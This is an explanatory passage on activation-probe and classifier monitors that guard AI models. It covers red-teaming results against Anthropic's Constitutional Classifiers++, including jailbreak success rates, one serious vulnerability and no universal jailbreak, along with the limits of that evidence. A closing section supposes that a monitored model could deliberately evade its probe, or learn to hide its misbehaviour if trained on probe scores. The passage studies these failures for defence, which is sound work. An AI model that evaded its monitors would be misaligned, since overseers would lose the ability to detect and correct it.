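Shade received no feedback from Iris, so it could not adapt its attacks to evade Iris. The fall from 8.27% to 0.56% is strong evidence that Iris can stop attacks aimed at Beam's existing safeguards. Attackers who could respond to Iris would make different attempts from the recorded ones, so this result does not predict how often they would succeed.

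### Live attacks on Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested its monitoring system against people trying to get past it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first trained a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public chat dataset. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

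The complete system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages. A probe on that model's states scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The probe can therefore use a much lower threshold than it could if every flag led to a refusal. For flagged exchanges, the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation.

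The second classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't pass to it. For attacks that the probe does pass on, the two should work better together than either does alone, because their scores on recorded attacks agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the small text classifier's also lowered the attack success rate on those recordings.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the complete system. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found no universal jailbreak, a single approach that does this for all eight. This test tells us more about adaptive attacks than a replay does, because people attacking a live system can respond to its refusals.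 But it covered the probe and the classifier together, so it does not show how well the probe would do by itself.

A rate based on a single discovery is also imprecise. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If the new system were no more robust than that one, and attempts were independent, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were no more robust than Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, which had 13 in 695,000, the chance would be about 12%. The result is therefore moderate evidence that the new system improves on the previous generation, and almost no evidence that it improves on the system without a probe.

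Failure to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't show that none exists. Participants in the same red-teaming program found none for the earlier two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the program later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of a red-teaming exercise depends on the participants' skill, time and tools as well as on the monitor.

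None of these three companies' monitors relies on the last layer alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues came closer in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where they retrained only a model's final layer to detect jailbreaks. The resulting detectors beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. However, retraining the layer changes the states it produces, so this result doesn't show how well a monitor on the original final-layer states would work or withstand adaptive attacks.

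### When the model is the one avoiding detection

The monitored model could also try to avoid detection, even without a user's help. Alfano and colleagues studied only misuse by users. They leave open whether their probe would still work if the model deliberately evaded it, and they consider this question especially important if developers use probe scores to train the model. A model trained to lower its score might stop misbehaving, or it might misbehave in ways the probe no longer detects.

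This matters because companies already use probes to monitor their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates. OpenAI lists red teaming separately from its tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.
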